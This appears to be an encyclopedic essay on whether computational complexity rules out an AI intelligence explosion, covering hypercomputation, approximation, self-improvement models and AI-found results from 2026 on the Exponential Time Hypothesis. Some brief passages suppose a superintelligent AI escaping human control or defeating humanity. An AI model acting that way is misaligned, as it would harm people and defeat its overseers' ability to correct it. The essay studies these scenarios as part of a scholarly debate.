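Quantum computers cannot decide any problem that is undecidable for conventional ones. A conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer by storing a list of its amplitudes and updating them after each operation, to whatever accuracy it needs. For n quantum bits, or qubits, the list has 2ⁿ entries, so 300 qubits would require more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. But undecidability does not depend on time or memory. If a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, a conventional computer with enough time and memory could solve it too by simulation, and Turing proved that no conventional computer can.

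Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, also conclude that quantum computers do not make hypercomputation possible. Measuring a qubit yields only one bit of information, even though its amplitudes can vary continuously and so may seem to store an infinite amount. Their account of complexity is less reliable. They write that no machine could factor whole numbers in finite time before Shor's algorithm, but any computer can do so by trying every possible divisor.

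Hypercomputation would therefore require something other than a quantum computer. Grabowska and Gunia list proposals such as completing infinitely many steps in a finite time and computing with infinitely precise numbers. The digits of one such number could record whether each program halts, but nobody knows how to produce or read it. Even a machine that could decide whether every ordinary program halts could not do the same for every program that uses the machine, because Turing's argument would apply again to those programs.

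In 2015 Yampolskiy had himself described an argument against building hypercomputers, which are machines more powerful than Turing machines. The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued that such machines are possible in theory, but that nobody can build them because they need information that is not computable. Wiedermann also argued that human intelligence has an upper bound in a class of problems called Σ₂, which includes deciding whether a program runs for ever on at least one input. That problem is even harder than the halting problem, so the bound is too high to show much about what people can do, but Wiedermann's objection to building hypercomputers does not depend on it.

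The 2018 reply does not answer Wiedermann's objection. In its section on the limits of intelligence, Yampolskiy quotes his 2015 statement that no future hardware, including quantum computers, will overcome the strict theoretical limits on computation. That statement concerns physical limits on speed, communication and energy, but it is in some tension with the suggestion that new kinds of computer will avoid most complexity limits.

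### How later writers used the exchange

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, group the complexity argument with three of Walsh's others as making a single point, that self-improvement, or becoming much smarter than people, may be hard. They call Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" and mention Yampolskiy's reply in one sentence. To counter the idea that intelligence is limited, they cite Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person and do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. This could make the machine very hard to control, but the same speedup would let an exhaustive search handle only 20 more switches.

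Logan and Braga reprinted Yampolskiy's reply in *AI and the Singularity* (2020), a collection by advocates and sceptics, and concluded only that there are well-argued positions on where AI research is heading. Grabowska and Gunia list a 2018 work by Yampolskiy among predictions of a singularity accelerated by quantum computers. In the reply itself, Yampolskiy only suggests quantum computing as a way around limits from complexity, and does not predict that quantum computers will bring about a singularity.

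Yampolskiy returned to the subject briefly in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He considers the objection that fundamental limits on computation make self-improvement impossible, and answers that such limits "are not a problem" if they lie above human capabilities. This resembles his 2015 remark about distant limits. His answer suits a paper about the dangers of AI, because a machine that surpasses people may be dangerous whether or not its intelligence grows exponentially, but it does not address Walsh's claim about approximation. The objections he lists for possible future analysis include Walsh's statement that speed alone does not bring intelligence, and Wiedermann's argument that even exponential growth in computing power cannot produce superintelligence.

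## Answers from speed, approximation and better algorithms, 2014 to 2026

Scott Aaronson accepts that computational complexity limits computers but points out that the same limits plausibly apply to human brains. A proof that P differs from NP would therefore give no reason to expect people to stay ahead of machines. To defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

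The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen quotes this passage in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and develops the reply at length. Branwen was answering two other sceptics, Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. In Branwen's summary, they argue that most tasks that need intelligence are NP-hard or worse, and that agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Slightly larger problems bring slightly greater rewards, with small long-term consequences, so they conclude that AI will change little. Branwen thinks almost every step is weak. But Walsh's conclusion is different, because an AI could change the world as much as Branwen expects without its intelligence growing exponentially.

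Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, had argued that people who work on computationally hard problems would never run out of work. Branwen answered that chess and Go are also computationally hard, yet machines already play both better than any human. The AI proofs of 2026 support Branwen's point in mathematics, which was Myhrvold's own example.

### Speed, near-optimal answers and small advantages

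Branwen argues that optimised code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, letting it solve problems several times larger. This is true of polynomial algorithms, but a thousandfold speedup lets an exhaustive search handle only about ten more switches. Buying more computers or copying an AI has the same effect as buying faster computers. A million copies that divide a search among themselves can handle about 20 more switches.

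Approximation is a better answer, as the world tour within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum shows. Branwen adds that engineers can often replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot may navigate less well than a person, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always locate itself. This works only when a substitute is good enough, so it doesn't help with guessing a password, where every character must be correct.

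Branwen replies that even when heuristics come close to the optimum, the small remaining gains can be valuable. A shipping company that removed the last 1 or 2 per cent of inefficiency from its routes would have a major advantage, because its profit margin is only a few per cent of revenue.

Small advantages can also compound. Branwen compares the 2016 chess program Komodo, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−476/400)), or about 0.94 points per game. If this means a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, Carlsen's chance of winning at least three games out of five is 10 × 0.06³ × 0.94² + 5 × 0.06⁴ × 0.94 + 0.06⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, so Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of best-of-five matches.

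The example ignores draws and assumes a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, which is already a large advantage. A player with a 51 per cent chance in each game would win only 52 per cent of best-of-five matches, and would need a match of about 21,000 games to reach 99.8 per cent. A machine that makes thousands of decisions a day could get that many repetitions. Such compounding could help a machine beat its rivals, but it does not show how the machine's intelligence could grow, since Komodo could win every match without improving.

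### What a better algorithm can do

A better algorithm can help far more than a faster chip. Exhaustive search over n switches takes 2ⁿ steps, so it can handle at most 59 switches in 10¹⁸ steps. An algorithm that takes 1.3ⁿ steps can handle 157. A millionfold speedup would raise the limit for exhaustive search only to 79, and matching the better algorithm would take a machine about 2 × 10²⁹ times faster. The better algorithm also gains more from faster hardware, since a millionfold speedup adds 53 switches to its limit instead of 20.

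These figures are realistic for 3-SAT. Before October 2026, the best algorithms with a guarantee for every formula took about 1.307ⁿ steps, ignoring smaller factors. Theorists expected such progress to reach a limit. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under this hypothesis, the base might fall from 1.3 to 1.1 or 1.01, but it could not get arbitrarily close to 1.

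### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An internal OpenAI model disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's model also found a disproof on the same day, 16 October, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), and both companies published on 26 October. OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula has a solution, and counts the solutions, for any fixed clause length. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as a polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), where the O hides a constant factor.

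The exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, but extremely slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still n for 65,536 variables, so the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search. Under the same assumptions, it falls to three quarters of n at 2⁶⁴ variables and to half of n at 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. For every positive c, the exponent falls below cn once the formula is large enough, which is why the hypothesis is false.

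The real algorithm is even less practical. The version in the paper's appendix only performs an exhaustive search below Szeider's threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The simpler version in the main text needs at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables before it does anything other than an exhaustive search.

OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but this is still enough to disprove the hypothesis. A computer cannot check that the formal theorem expresses the intended result, so a person has to compare them. Szeider did this for OpenAI's theorem and found that it correctly states the result with the slower running time. Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper, including the faster running time.

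OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as raw research data and said that it had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. For this result, OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI's first version was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Novaknown writes that by 28 November the three examiners had not issued a report but had proposed an online meeting before the end of the year.

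Both companies' Lean proofs measure time on a theoretical machine, but on 6 November Carlos Toledo reported computer checks that extend the results to a model of an ordinary computer. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already written simpler proofs within days of the announcement. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an 18-page elementary proof by late November. They used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. The case against the hypothesis therefore no longer depends on either company's proof.

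The disproof does not show that P equals NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would need an exponent that grows no faster than a multiple of log n, but this algorithm's exponent is only slightly smaller than n. Even an algorithm that took 2^√n steps, an example from *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), would leave open whether P equals NP.

The result also does not help with every NP-hard problem. Computational Complexity notes that the best running time for the travelling salesman problem is still roughly 2ⁿ, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A simple translation has one variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, so n cities need n² variables, or 400 for 20 cities. An algorithm slightly faster than exponential in n² can still be far slower than one exponential in n.

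For Walsh's argument, the disproof removes a theoretical limit but leaves a practical one unchanged. Successive doublings of computing speed can now add increasing numbers of variables to the largest 3-SAT formula a machine is sure to solve, but with OpenAI's algorithm this increase begins only at sizes that no computer could store.

Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger one. One result from these papers was that nobody could find a clique of k people much faster than by trying every group of k. That may still be true, but it no longer has a proof. The Unique Games proof had strengthened Walsh's case earlier the same month, so AI mathematics has moved the known limits in both directions.

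### The Fourier transform and matrix multiplication

Algorithms can also improve for problems that are already easy. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies. The direct method takes about n² steps for n measurements, while the fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that is roughly 50,000 times fewer steps.

In October 2026 OpenAI published algorithms that compute the Fourier transform and multiply whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new running time as about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. For a billion measurements this saves less than a trillionth of the work, even if the new algorithms have the same constant factors as the old ones.

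The October collection also includes a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. The best previous exponent was about 2.37, and the schoolbook method's is 3. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on such multiplications, so a practical version could make AI cheaper to train. But programmers do not use the methods with exponents near 2.37 because their constant factors are enormous, and a lower exponent alone does not show that the new method is practical.

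### Is improving AI itself intractable?

Walsh never showed that a machine must solve intractable problems to improve itself. Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, tried to show this in 2014. He compared designing a mind with computational chemistry, in which even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. He wrote that if designing intelligence is like that, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The AI does twice the team's work in the same time, but this yields only √2, or 1.41, times the intelligence, which is about 70 per cent of 2.

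This calculation assumes that the team's work produces a system only as intelligent as the team, although the team has just built one twice as intelligent. If the team's work produced intelligence 2, twice as much work produces 2√2, or 2.83, which is 141 per cent of the AI's level. Later generations reach 3.36 and 3.67 and approach 4 without passing it. Naam's follow-up article assumes that intelligence 1 can create intelligence 2, and its charts show similar levelling off in almost every case in which difficulty rises faster than intelligence. The corrected model still has no runaway growth, but it levels off well above the human level.

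Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI need never build a successor less intelligent than itself, because it can easily copy itself, and that Good and Vinge required only that improvement pass the human level, not that it continue forever. Branwen also points out that Naam gives each generation the same amount of computation, although an AI could acquire more. If the available computation instead doubles with each generation in the corrected model, intelligence also doubles, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

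The levelling off also depends on every generation starting from nothing. If each one builds on earlier work instead, going from intelligence 10 to 11 takes 11² − 10² = 21 units of work, and going from 20 to 21 takes 41. A machine at level 20 works twice as fast as one at level 10, so the two steps take about the same time. Intelligence then rises at a steady rate, with no ceiling and no explosion. Difficulty that grows with the square of intelligence therefore supports Walsh's argument if computing resources stay fixed, but not if they grow fast enough.

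Branwen's comparison with animals suggests that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. A house mouse has about 284 times as many neurons as a fly but hardly seems 284 times as intelligent, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron apparently added less intelligence than the one before, yet people have remade the Earth and driven many other species extinct. This is good evidence against the claim that small gains in intelligence change little, but it does not show that intelligence can grow exponentially.

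Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, derives linear growth by a similar argument. He starts from Nick Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a rate that approaches a constant. Benthall suggests this could happen because a system makes the easiest discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one.

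He then argues that a system cannot improve its predictions much by changing only itself. In his model, a system predicts by using Bayes' rule to update its prior beliefs on data. It can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and run as fast as its hardware allows. It has no intelligent way to improve its prior without data, which it can get only by interacting with the world.

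These limits exist, but the model does not show how close any system is to them. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard in general, so real systems rely on approximations that may leave much room for improvement. Engineers also improve what amounts to a neural network's prior by testing different designs on data they already have, and an AI could do the same. Benthall says his argument is not decisive and concludes that regulators should pay more attention to hardware and data.

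How high the limits are matters more than whether they exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists several possible ceilings. At the highest level, even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and might face intractable prediction problems. Progress could stop below that level because of limits on available energy and matter, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data. Complexity theory bears mainly on the highest ceiling, so an AI might stop improving long before reaching it.

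Ord's equation for growth under a ceiling K is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is capability. While A is far below K, the second term is tiny and growth is almost exponential. If capability would otherwise double every year, a ceiling four times the starting level ends this phase almost at once, but a ceiling a million times the starting level allows nearly 20 doublings. Walsh's singularity requires intelligence to start growing exponentially and exceed the human level by orders of magnitude, which could happen below a high enough ceiling.

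A true mathematical singularity is much harder to reach, because the time to design and build each generation would have to shrink towards zero. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to build, starting at two years. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years. If no generation can take less than a month, growth settles at one doubling a month after the first few generations. Ord considers such a minimum very likely, but Walsh's conclusion would still not follow, since doubling every month is exponential growth.

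Measurements of AI progress cannot yet show where the ceiling is. Ord points out that the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI can complete. That length could rise to infinity because the AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked other abilities such as creativity. Ord argues that even with a good measure, returns that rise or fall over a limited period are only weak evidence about what will happen later.
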